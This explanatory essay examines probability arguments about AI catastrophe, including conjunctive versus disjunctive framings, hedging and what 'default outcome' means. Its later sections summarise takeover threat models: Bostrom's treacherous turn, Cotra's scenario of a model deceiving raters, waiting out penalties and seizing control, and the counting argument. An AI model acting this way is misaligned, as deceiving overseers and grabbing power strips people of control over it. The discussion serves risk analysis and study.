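# Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments about AI catastrophe, and whether catastrophe is the default outcome

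## The dispute and the probability rules behind it

Arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will end in catastrophe tend to take one of two forms. In the first, catastrophe requires a long series of failures: somebody has to build very powerful systems, the systems have to pursue the wrong aims, people have to use them anyway, and every later attempt to control them has to fail. Since any of these steps might not happen, proponents conclude that the whole series is unlikely. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used this structure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He thought this risk disturbingly large, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

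People on the other side hold that survival is what requires a long run of successes. In their view, researchers have to solve a hard technical problem in time, the companies building the systems have to recognise a real solution, and governments have to avoid wrecking the effort. Failure at any of these points is enough to cause catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out this view under his forum name, So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Soares put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

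The two headline figures measure slightly different things, since one covers the period to 2070 and the other covers a lifetime. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, allows a cleaner comparison by giving his own probabilities for the three premises in a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. His are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, while Carlsmith's multiply to about 5%. Most of the gap therefore remains when both estimate the same premises for the same date.

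### Terms

An AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI. Other definitions differ. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach, and he is 95% confident that permanent, unintended disempowerment would qualify. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but people still run their own private lives, which the definition above includes if the arrangement is permanent. Online, people usually just quote a probability called p(doom), where "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, as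 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. Stricter definitions give lower probabilities, so two people can quote different figures while expecting the same future.

An AI system is aligned if its aims and behaviour fit what its makers, or humanity, intend. The degree of alignment required also varies between arguments. Carlsmith's argument depends on whether a system would seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters after release. Soares requires alignment good enough that well-meaning people could use the system to make the world safe, and a system that meets Carlsmith's standard could still fall short of this.

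In a conjunctive argument, an outcome occurs only if all of several conditions hold, while in a disjunctive argument any one of them is enough. A picnic that needs both dry weather and a free Saturday can't be likelier than dry weather alone. If either a failed alarm or a broken-down bus would make someone late, lateness is at least as likely as the alarm failing. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, states both rules for disasters in general and gives Carlsmith and Soares as its two examples from AI. It adds that real disasters mix the two forms; for example, one might happen if A and B both hold, or if C holds by itself.

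Critch and Tsimerman (2025) make a disjunctive argument in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They sort the ways AI could kill everyone into five pathways. Four are defined by who intends the killing, which could be a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself, and the fifth covers killing that nobody intends. Humanity has to block all five to prevent this outcome. As they note, this is true by definition, and it doesn't show how likely any of the pathways is.

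Whether the problem is "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" depends on which outcome is meant, which can confuse newcomers. Soares calls his view disjunctive in the title of his post, but the post lists things that all have to go right, which looks like a conjunction. Being disjunctive about ruin is the same as being conjunctive about survival, because if survival needs every item on the list, then missing any item brings ruin.

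Smaller claims within the argument can also be conjunctive or disjunctive. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* treats the claim that AI will quickly overtake human scientists as disjunctive, because any one of speed, mathematical skill or the ability to run on more hardware might be enough. On this view, the rival claim that AI will reach human level in science and stay near it long enough for society to adjust is conjunctive.

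### Four rules

P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B | A) is the conditional probability of B given that A has happened. Much of the dispute is about whether people estimate conditional probabilities well.

**The complement rule.** The probability that something does not happen is one minus the probability that it does:

$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A)$$

A 30% chance of rain means a 70% chance of no rain. Likewise, Carlsmith's 5% means a 95% chance of reaching 2070 without the kind of catastrophe he describes, and Soares's figure means a less than 10% chance of survival.

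**The chain rule.** For two things both to happen, the first has to happen, and then the second has to happen in a world where the first already has:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose a morning train runs on time on 80% of days, and on those days a passenger makes the connecting bus 90% of the time. The chance of a punctual train and a caught bus is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. How often the passenger catches the bus on days when the train is late doesn't enter into it. Longer chains work the same way, with each new step conditional on everything before it:

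$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

*AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a forum post, estimates the risk from the first project to build AGI. It gives a 35% chance that the system is goal-directed in a way that could give it a reason to take over, 25% that its makers then fail to align it, 75% that it then gets access to the outside world, and 80% that it is then powerful enough to succeed. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they can be multiplied, which gives 5.25%. The post also warns that having many steps doesn't by itself make a conclusion improbable, since ten steps at 99% each still multiply to about 90%.

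Two events are **independent** when learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so P(B | A) = P(B). Multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives the probability that both happen only if they are independent.

An example with two dice shows what happens otherwise. A is the event that the first die shows a six, which has probability 1/6, and we can pair it with different facts about the total of the two dice.

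| Second event (B) | P(B) by itself | P(A) × P(B) | True P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is exactly 7 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| The total is 11 or more | 1/12 | 1/72 | 1/18 |
| The total is 6 or less | 5/12 | 5/72 | 0 |

The shortcut of multiplying the unconditional probabilities works for a total of exactly seven. Whatever the first die shows, one face of the second will make seven, so the first die doesn't affect the chance of that total. But a six on the first die raises the chance of a total of eleven or more from 1/12 to 1/3, because a five or a six on the second is then enough. Here the shortcut gives only a quarter of the correct answer. In the last row, the events can't both happen, but the shortcut gives a probability of about 7%.

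So ignoring dependence between steps can make an estimate too high or too low. When steps tend to happen together, the product of their unconditional probabilities is too low, whether the steps are successes or failures. Carlsmith warns that people using his method may treat the premises as less connected than they are, because it is hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier ones are true. Soares grants that his requirements for survival are also correlated, and that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances.

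**The formula for "at least one of".** The easy route to the probability that at least one of several things happens is to work out the probability that none of them does and subtract it from one. For two events:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = 1 - P(\text{not } A) \times P(\text{not } B \mid \text{not } A)$$

The chance of at least one six in two throws of a die is 1 − (5/6 × 5/6) = 11/36, or about 31%. Adding 1/6 and 1/6 gives 12/36, which is slightly too high because it counts the double six twice. For n independent events, each with probability p, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

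Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the conditional part with a castaway on an island. Two companies might each send a boat, and either boat is enough for a rescue. The castaway's chances depend on the probability that the second company sends a boat *given that the first doesn't*, because a second boat makes no difference if the first has come. They give no figures, but suppose each company sends a boat half the time. If the two decide independently, the castaway has a 75% chance of rescue. Now suppose the storms that keep one boat in harbour usually keep the other there too, so that when the first doesn't come, the second comes only 20% of the time. The chance of rescue drops to 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%, even though each company still sends a boat half the time.

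The four routes to human survival that Cappelen and colleagues describe work like the boats, in that any one of them is enough. Science may hit a barrier before AI becomes dangerous, humanity may ban the research, powerful systems may have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people may reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals do. Cappelen and colleagues judge each route assuming that the earlier ones have failed, so they also don't have to decide how to classify a future in which two routes succeed at once.

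The formula also shows how a small risk grows with repetition. If each AGI project independently carried the 5.25% risk from the forum post, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 24% after five projects and 66% after twenty. The post's overall figure is only about 25%, although its author expects a very large number of projects, thinks their outcomes are highly correlated, and expects the risk per project to fall as developers get better at alignment and monitoring. The assumptions of correlation and falling risk both lower the total, and they have to be justified separately from the formula.

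### The people involved, and why they argue about form

Among the participants in the dispute, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are academic philosophers, and Soares belongs to a group at MIRI that has worked on alignment for years and is known for its pessimism. Soares brought forecasters into the dispute by using the election analyst Nate Silver as an example of how a stage-by-stage estimate can go wrong. Much of the rest takes place in blog posts and comment threads, where people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten or more can argue line by line.

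They argue about form because they have little data to calculate from. Insurers can price house fires from records of past fires, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that there is no standard method for arriving at a p(doom). The natural response is to divide the question into smaller ones that feel easier to judge, then combine the answers using the rules above. But whoever divides the question chooses how many smaller questions there are, and whether they concern the conditions for catastrophe or for survival. While writing his report, Carlsmith noted that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises will lower the result whatever the truth is. He also thought that an argument with very few premises can hide how much it assumes. After reading the report, Soares complained that its final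 number might depend mostly on the choice of whether to treat catastrophe or survival as the conjunction.

The form of the argument also affects which side has to explain its view. Soares wrote his 2022 post because people kept telling him that he seemed to think humanity would have to thread a needle to reach catastrophe, when he thought it would have to thread one to survive. Cappelen and colleagues openly say they see an advantage in starting from survival. Listeners will call a story of destruction speculative, they argue, but optimists who are asked how humanity survives have to tell a story of their own, which may be just as speculative.

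*AI doom is not only disjunctive* suggests that arguing over whether the risk is conjunctive or disjunctive mostly distracts people from the probabilities of the individual parts, since one can write any event as either kind of combination.

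## Why any estimate can be written both ways, and how the choice moves the number

Two rules of logic, De Morgan's laws, turn any "and" claim into an "or" claim about the opposite outcome. They carry the name of the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, and for two statements they read:

$$\text{not }(A \text{ and } B) = (\text{not } A) \text{ or } (\text{not } B)$$

$$\text{not }(A \text{ or } B) = (\text{not } A) \text{ and } (\text{not } B)$$

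A door with two locks opens only if both keys turn, so it stays shut if either key sticks. The same reasoning works for any number of conditions. Suppose AI catastrophe happens exactly when (A) somebody builds a system powerful enough to take control, (B) its aims give it a reason to do so, and (C) every attempt to stop it fails. Then humanity survives exactly when nobody builds such a system, or its aims give it no reason to take control, or somebody stops it. So "catastrophe needs A, B and C" is the same claim as "survival needs not-A, not-B or not-C".

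The numbers agree too. Let A have a probability of 0.6, B a probability of 0.5 once A has happened, and C a probability of 0.4 once A and B have both happened. The chain rule gives

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.12$$

We can calculate the chance of survival directly by taking the ways of avoiding catastrophe in the same order. There is a 40% chance that nobody builds the system, a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance that somebody builds it but its aims are harmless, and a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18% chance that it is dangerous but somebody stops it.

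$$P(\text{survival}) = 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.88$$

The overall chance of escape must equal one minus 0.12, which is 0.88. Adding the three chances of escape, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, would give an impossible 150%.

The 12% figure assumes that catastrophe happens exactly when A, B and C all hold. In ordinary speech, "catastrophe needs A, B and C" leaves open whether catastrophe always follows when all three hold. If it doesn't, 12% is too high. If catastrophe can also happen without one of the three, 12% may be too low. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end civilisation, addresses the second problem by splitting the total risk in two. One part passes through a specified catastrophe and the other doesn't, for instance because people lose power gradually and permanently. Leaving out the second part requires openly assuming that its probability is zero.

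When Carlsmith turns his 5% into 95%, the 95% is the chance of avoiding the scenario he describes. He would add a percentage point or two to the 5% for similar disasters that don't fit all his premises, such as one in which somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He leaves out cases in which the wrong people gain power through AI. Rewriting the argument in its positive form counts all these cases as survival, because the 5% didn't include them.

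Many estimates mix the two forms anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities: p₁ for the arrival of transformative AI, p₂ for an AI takeover if it arrives, and p₃ and p₄ for failures of alignment and of corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it. Doom needs transformative AI and a takeover, and then either of the two failures is enough:

$$P(\text{doom}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times [1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)]$$

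This formula has an "or" inside an "and". With every probability at 50%, it gives about 19%. If four steps all had to happen, the result would be 6%, and if any one of the four were enough, it would be 94%.

### An argument on LessWrong in 2011

By 2011, people on the forum LessWrong were already arguing about which form applies to AI. The subject was an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design until it far surpasses people. Luke Muehlhauser, the new head of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), announced in *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011) that he and Anna Salamon would post pieces of an academic overview of the idea for comment. Their draft introduction described the explosion as a disjunctive event, one that could come about along many paths, like the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. They wrote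 that people tend to underestimate how likely such events are.

*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a post from about the same time, disputes that passage with the example of a shopper called Mary. Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, is thirsty, or needs a new coffee machine. Described this way, a purchase sounds likely. But she will buy something only if she has money, has some need, and finds the supermarket open, and described this way, the same purchase sounds less likely. The post concludes that listing many reasons for an event doesn't make it probable, since it can be no more probable than its basic requirements. In the case of AI, it argues, vague phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement" hide those requirements.

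Mary's two lists describe the same outcome, so they aren't De Morgan opposites. They fit together as a single structure: money *and* an open shop *and* (hunger *or* thirst *or* a broken coffee machine). If there is a 90% chance that she has money, and an 80% chance that the shop is open when she does, the chance of a purchase can't go above 72%, however many more reasons for shopping anyone adds. The author was right that there is a ceiling, but the example doesn't show how low the ceiling is for AI. One commenter made this complaint and offered his own list of requirements. Self-improvement would have to be useful for most systems with goals, there would have to be a lot of room for improvement, programmers would have to be building systems with goals, and one of those systems would some day have to be powerful enough to act on its goals. He gave the first three at least 98% each, which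 multiply to at least 94%, so in his view nearly all the doubt lay in the fourth.

Another commenter called the question in the title a false dichotomy. Whether AI wipes out humanity is a Boolean function, meaning a statement whose truth depends only on whether simpler statements are true, and every Boolean function can be written both ways. Disjunctive normal form uses "or" to join groups of "and"s, while conjunctive normal form uses "and" to join groups of "or"s. The example of Mary's purchase above is in conjunctive normal form. In disjunctive normal form it becomes (money and open and hungry) or (money and open and thirsty) or (money and open and needs a coffee machine). Wolfram Science compares converting between the two forms to expanding and factoring a polynomial.

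A third commenter suggested putting the argument into conjunctive normal form to see how conjunctive it is. This doesn't work if it means counting the "and"s, because one can always add more. "It will rain tomorrow" is equivalent to "it will rain or the bus will be late, and it will rain or the bus will not be late". The second sentence is a conjunction with two parts, but it is exactly as likely as rain. Even the shortest version depends on which simple statements one starts from. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had similarly said that June, in an interview that the post quotes, that any prediction can be rephrased to sound like the product of indefinitely many conjunctions.

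Karnofsky still thought that a great many questionable things had to be true together for the Singularity Institute's work to be useful. That is different from claiming that AI is dangerous. The case for donating requires both that the danger is real and that this particular group can reduce it, so it could easily fail even if the risk were high. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a related LessWrong post, conflates the case for AI risk with the case for donating when it calls the former "strongly conjunctive" and concludes that the institute is probably a bad choice of charity.

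The finished overview, published as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) in *Intelligence Explosion*, contains both forms of argument. Its abstract claims that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that human-level AI would probably lead to vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. A catastrophe of this kind requires all three steps. The many paths in the draft lead to the explosion, which is only part of that sequence.

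### What happens when people hedge

The form of the argument makes no difference if a person's probabilities are consistent, but Soares worries about people whose probabilities aren't. People asked a hard question about the future often try to look reasonably uncertain by staying near 50%. If they do this for each of n steps, they get a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ when all the steps must happen and about (2ⁿ − 1) in 2ⁿ when any one is enough.

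| Number of steps (n) | All must happen | Any one is enough | Second figure ÷ first | Gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 = 12.5% | 7/8 = 87.5% | 7 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1/64 ≈ 1.6% | 63/64 ≈ 98.4% | 63 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1% | 1,023/1,024 ≈ 99.9% | 1,023 | 3.0 |

Someone who hedges by giving each of ten steps a 50% chance will get about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if catastrophe requires all ten, and near certainty of it if survival does. This doesn't contradict De Morgan's laws, which guarantee agreement only between a list and its own negation. Six conditions for survival are a new list with new questions, and a person could answer 50% to those as well.

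In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) arrive at the same arithmetic without any psychology. They imagine civilisations facing N independent threats, and they treat every survival rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely for each threat, which they think is reasonable when there is little quantitative information. The average survival rate for one threat is then 50%, so the chance of surviving all of them is 1 in 2ᴺ, and ten threats give a 99.9% chance of destruction. (They calculate this before bringing in the doomsday argument, which is the paper's main subject.) But somebody could just as well apply the same assumption to survival as a whole, and would then get a 50% chance of surviving however many threats there were.

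Their paper also considers cases where the number of threats is unknown. In one, half of all civilisations survive each threat, and the number of threats averages three but could be zero or many. The formula gives a 40% chance of survival (the paper prints 0.8, apparently by mistake), compared with 12.5% if there were exactly three threats. The difference comes mostly from the worlds with few threats or none. So if some items on a list may not be real obstacles, multiplying through the whole list can give too low a probability, whether the list is of conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

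Soares suspected that Carlsmith's answer owed a lot to hedging. Giving every premise 50% would produce 1.6% with the six premises of the main report and 12.5% with the three in its appendix, and Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two totals, 4.4%. This is weak evidence of hedging. For an estimate to stay at 5%, the geometric mean of the premises' probabilities has to be about 37% with three premises, 61% with six and 74% with ten. Carlsmith's three probabilities (65%, 35% and 20%) have a geometric mean of 36%, and his six have a geometric mean of 61%. Somebody who drifted towards 50% whatever the question wouldn't show that pattern. His total is also slightly higher with six premises (5.1%) than with three (4.6%), whereas hedging would make it much lower. But he says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, and that he was used to thinking in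 terms of the six premises by the time he wrote the short one, so the agreement between the two totals can't show that the original 5% was free of hedging.

Soares ran a similar test on himself. His probabilities for the three-premise version had multiplied to 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower total, then quickly assigned its premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His estimate fell by eight percentage points even though he knew about the effect and was looking for it.

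His figures also show which premises account for the drop. In the short version, he gave 95% to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use. The long version replaces this with two premises, to which he gave 100% and 90%. Likewise, the last premise of the short version, also at 95%, corresponds to three premises in the long one at 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 90%. He was rounding everything to the nearest 5%. To split a 95% premise into two equally doubtful ones, he would have needed 97.5% for each, but his rounding only allowed 95% or 100%. Some of the eight points may therefore come from rounding, though such rounding is itself one way that extra steps lower a total. This is one person's quick exercise, and the drop is much smaller than the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, who still differ by more than a factor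 of ten on either version.

### Why the positive wording doesn't help

Carlsmith's appendix also contains versions of the argument in positive terms. The short one has three premises: it won't be possible and affordable to build the relevant systems before 2070 (35%); if it is, safe systems won't be much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones (65%); and if they are, the dangerous ones still won't disempower humanity (80%). Survival follows if any of these is true, so its probability is 35% + 42% + 18%, or about 95%.

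Each number here is one minus its counterpart in the negative version, so the total had to be about 95%. Someone who tends to give probabilities near 50% will do so in both wordings, and will get a 1-in-8 chance of catastrophe from three premises either way. This is why Soares was not reassured when a conjunctive 5% became a disjunctive 95%.

The positive version guards against a different mistake, and Carlsmith replied that this was its main purpose. Some people think scepticism is a virtue, so they give any claim a low probability. A reader might think each of six steps is 50% likely but mark every claim down to 40%. Given the negative version, this reader puts catastrophe at 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. Given the positive version, they mark down each chance of escape instead, so each step towards catastrophe gets 60% and the total is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The elevenfold difference lets the reader see that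 something has gone wrong. A reader who stays at 50% gets 1.6% from both versions, so they see no discrepancy.

Soares recommends listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive next to the things that must all go wrong for catastrophe. His example of a survival list has three requirements, and he imagines a cautious person whose answers imply a 22.5% chance of survival. If that person also accepted Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe, the two probabilities would add up to only 27.5%. Giving 50% to every item on two lists of three implies a 12.5% chance of catastrophe and a 12.5% chance of survival, which leaves 75% unaccounted for. Since one of the two outcomes has to happen, some of the person's answers must be wrong, and they have to decide which ones to change.

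The comparison doesn't show which list is wrong, so they have to recheck the individual items. They may have given the steps to catastrophe probabilities that are too low. Or the survival list may include items that would help but aren't necessary. In that case its product is too low, and most of the futures that neither list counts are ones in which people survive without some of those items.

### Whether an argument has a true form

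Carlsmith accepted that comparing two conjunctive lists was helpful, but not that every argument should get the same treatment. He thinks arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good formulation captures. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. This really is a conjunction, so the right way to judge it is to estimate the parts more or less separately and multiply. He thinks over-specific forecasts about how some technology will develop are also conjunctions, though less obviously. In his view, it takes a kind of taste to divide an argument so that it shows exactly as much conjunctiveness as it has.

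You can split the rain forecast into two parts or two hundred without changing its meaning, so no number of parts is the correct one. You can also write the shark prediction as a disjunction: you will be fine if you don't win the lottery, or lightning doesn't strike you, or the shark doesn't attack you.

Expressing a probability as a run of coin flips gives a measure that no rewording can change, but it is only the final probability in different units. An event with a 5% probability is as surprising as a little over four heads in a row from a fair coin, whether its description has one premise or ten. If lightning, shark and lottery each had a one-in-a-million chance and were independent, the combination would be as surprising as about sixty heads in a row. This measure can't help anybody find the probability in the first place, which is what Carlsmith wants a good formulation for.

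A claim is better understood as truly conjunctive to the extent that real doubt remains at each step after the previous ones have happened. Somebody who has won the lottery and been struck by lightning is still very unlikely to meet a shark. By contrast, a train from London to Edinburgh that has reached York will almost certainly reach Newcastle. One could describe its arrival in Edinburgh as a conjunction of twenty stations, but adding more stations to the list shouldn't lower anyone's estimate. If catastrophe is truly conjunctive in this sense, survival is truly disjunctive, so De Morgan's laws don't undermine the distinction. This definition also fits Soares's own advice that the later conditional probabilities should become so extreme that splitting the claim further can't drive the total down.

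Some of Carlsmith's premises seem to describe successive stages of the same process. His fourth is that AI systems seeking power will do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and his fifth is that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. He told Soares that basically any story of catastrophe implies damage on that scale, so the fourth premise is a stage before the fifth. It's legitimate to ask how likely the fifth is given the fourth, and Carlsmith's report put that probability at 40%. But in the same exchange with Soares, he said he had been thinking of revising that figure because the two outcomes might be more correlated than he had allowed. If the 40% became 80%, his overall estimate would double to about 10%.

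When several steps are correlated because they share a cause, Carlsmith advises making that cause a separate premise. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is generally incompetent at handling AI. If it is, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Working through the steps in order gives the same result, but only if the estimator raises the second to 82% and the third to 89%, and few people would arrive at those numbers by intuition. If competence is a separate premise, the estimator only has to consider two fairly simple cases.

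Carlsmith suggested general incompetence and a very fast rise in AI abilities as possible factors of this kind. He doubted that much in the world connects the difficulty of alignment with when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds. The best link he could find was in the evidence, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, is pessimistic about all of these questions, and being right about some of them would be a reason to trust him on the rest. Carlsmith also sketched an alternative two-step argument, in which one estimates the chance of AGI by 2070 and then the chance that the pessimists at MIRI are right about what follows.

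Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive, but he thought that survival was the conjunctive outcome here and that Carlsmith had put the argument in the wrong form. If how conjunctive an argument is depends on how much doubt remains at each step, this disagreement is hard to separate from their disagreement about AI itself. Soares gives the later steps 95% each, and he expects most of humanity's chance of survival to come from having more time than he predicts, so he sees only one doubtful step. Carlsmith has real doubts about all three of the same premises. He wrote that he puts significant weight on "no" for many premises to which Soares gives more than 90%, and that this adds up.

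## What it means to call catastrophe the default outcome

Many pessimists about AI say that catastrophe is the default outcome, meaning that it will happen unless something specific prevents it. People use the phrase to make four different claims, which a car on a winding mountain road can illustrate.

"If nobody steers, the car will leave the road at the first sharp bend" is a conditional claim about what happens if nobody makes a special effort. A forecast also takes into account what people will actually do. Almost every car has a driver who steers, so the forecast for any given car is that it will arrive. A third kind of claim is about the range of possibilities, such as the claim that the vast majority of ways to turn the wheel during the journey end in a ditch. Finally, a passenger might refuse to get in until the driver shows a licence, which puts the burden of proof on the driver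 even if the passenger thinks a crash is unlikely.

The conditional claim can be true when the forecast is false. Suppose a car crashes on 99% of journeys when nobody steers and on 0.01% when somebody does, and somebody steers on 99.99% of journeys. Then

$$P(\text{crash}) = 0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0002$$

A crash is the default outcome if nobody steers, but the forecast probability of a crash is about 0.02%. Turning a conditional claim about AI into a forecast likewise requires estimating how likely people are to make the effort to prevent catastrophe, and how likely catastrophe is if they do.

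### What the main texts claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom titled the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) "Is the default outcome doom?". A superintelligence is a system that vastly exceeds human abilities in almost every area. Bostrom argued that the first one may be powerful enough to shape the future, could easily have goals unlike ours, and would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit, whatever its goals were. People are made of useful resources and depend on many more, so such a system could have both the power and a reason to destroy us. This argument doesn't show that catastrophe is highly probable, because it relies on claims about what "may" or "could easily" be true. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a step-by-step reconstruction, Betz (2017) accordingly states the thesis that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome".

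Two obvious objections are that the makers would test the system first and that they would give it good goals. Bostrom replied to the first that a system with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, a possibility he called the treacherous turn. On the second, *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary, gives the example of a system that is asked to make people smile and does so by intervening on their facial muscles. The system may know what its makers meant, but its goal is still to produce smiles. Bostrom's default therefore already includes some testing and good intentions, but not the more demanding safety strategies he examines later in the book.

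Ajeya Cotra specifies the missing effort more precisely in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many hard tasks and rewards it when human raters like the results. Alex becomes good at planning and learns how its training works. Because the raters make systematic mistakes, Alex can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by doing what they want. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, and people gradually lose track of what the copies are doing. At that point, Alex could better achieve almost any goal it might have by seizing control than by continuing to please people. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

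Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, this kind of training can produce systems that advance frontier science, and the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She assumed racing and weak precautions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed in them. If there is a 25% chance that all three assumptions hold, and a 60% chance of takeover when they do, those futures contribute 15 percentage points to the total risk. The rest depends on what happens when people take more care or the technology develops differently. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky, her colleague at the time, likewise explained "by default" as the absence of specific countermeasures.

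Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, goes further and turns his conditional claims into a forecast. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for the case for ruin as explicit premises, and Bensinger offered five. The first three begin "as a strong default, absent alignment breakthroughs". They concern AGI systems that can do scientific research at a human level:

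1. Systems that understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. The systems won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will make early systems powerful enough to understand their situation and kill everyone. (Here the default also assumes no breakthrough in global coordination.)
4. If breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, then, given the first three premises, early systems will very probably kill everyone.
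5. Breakthroughs are indeed very unlikely to come in time.

The premises don't amount to a forecast without the fifth. Someone could accept the first three and still expect a breakthrough that makes survival likely. Bensinger also noted that a critic might accept all three "strong defaults" but deny that they are strong enough in combination. If each had a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be about 73%.

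Yudkowsky and Soares make their conditional claim in the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response, they hold that AI systems trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect once they are more powerful than people. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this close to certain, whereas Cotra called takeover more likely than not under her assumptions. Whether anyone will build such a system is a separate question, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban. A reader who accepted everything in the book but expected a ban to work would forecast survival. Soares's own probability of ruin, more than 90%, is a forecast because it accounts for people's efforts to prevent it.

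A commenter on MIRI's essay *The problem* suggested that the group likes to talk about default outcomes because nobody can model the period between now and superintelligence with much confidence. Ignoring the details of that period makes sense if nearly every course of events leads to the same outcome. But the same discussion includes an estimate that three years of work with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. If that is right, a forecast has to consider what happens along the way.

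### The counting argument

The claim about the range of possibilities is the basis of what people call the counting argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A great many different goals would lead a capable system to behave well during training.
2. If the system later became powerful enough, most of those goals would lead it to kill or disempower people.
3. Training doesn't favour the harmless goals strongly enough to make up for how few of them there are.
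4. So a trained system will probably have a harmful goal.

The treacherous turn supports the first premise, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to cooperate while people can still correct it. Some situations also never arise in training, so trainers can't penalise what a system would do in them. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, illustrates their concern with the example of an AI that replaces people with puppets that call it helpful, which no system can do during training.

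For the second premise, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* considers plans instead of goals. Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random, with the odds weighted by its length, from all those that would succeed in some extremely ambitious project, such as running a human mind on a computer. He thinks the plan would almost certainly kill everyone, because plans for hard projects tend to work better if they also gather resources and remove potential threats. He then needs a form of the third premise, that today's methods will produce something more like a random plan than like one that brilliant people would write.

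How much the third premise matters is easiest to see with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmless goal})}{P(\text{harmful goal})} = \frac{\text{number of harmless goals}}{\text{number of harmful goals}} \times r$$

Here r is how many times more likely training is to produce a typical harmless goal than a typical harmful one. Suppose there are a million harmful goals for every harmless one. If r is 1, the chance of a harmless goal is about one in a million. If r is a million, the chance is 50%, and if r is a hundred million, it is 99%. Counting goals is therefore very little help in working out this chance without an estimate of r.

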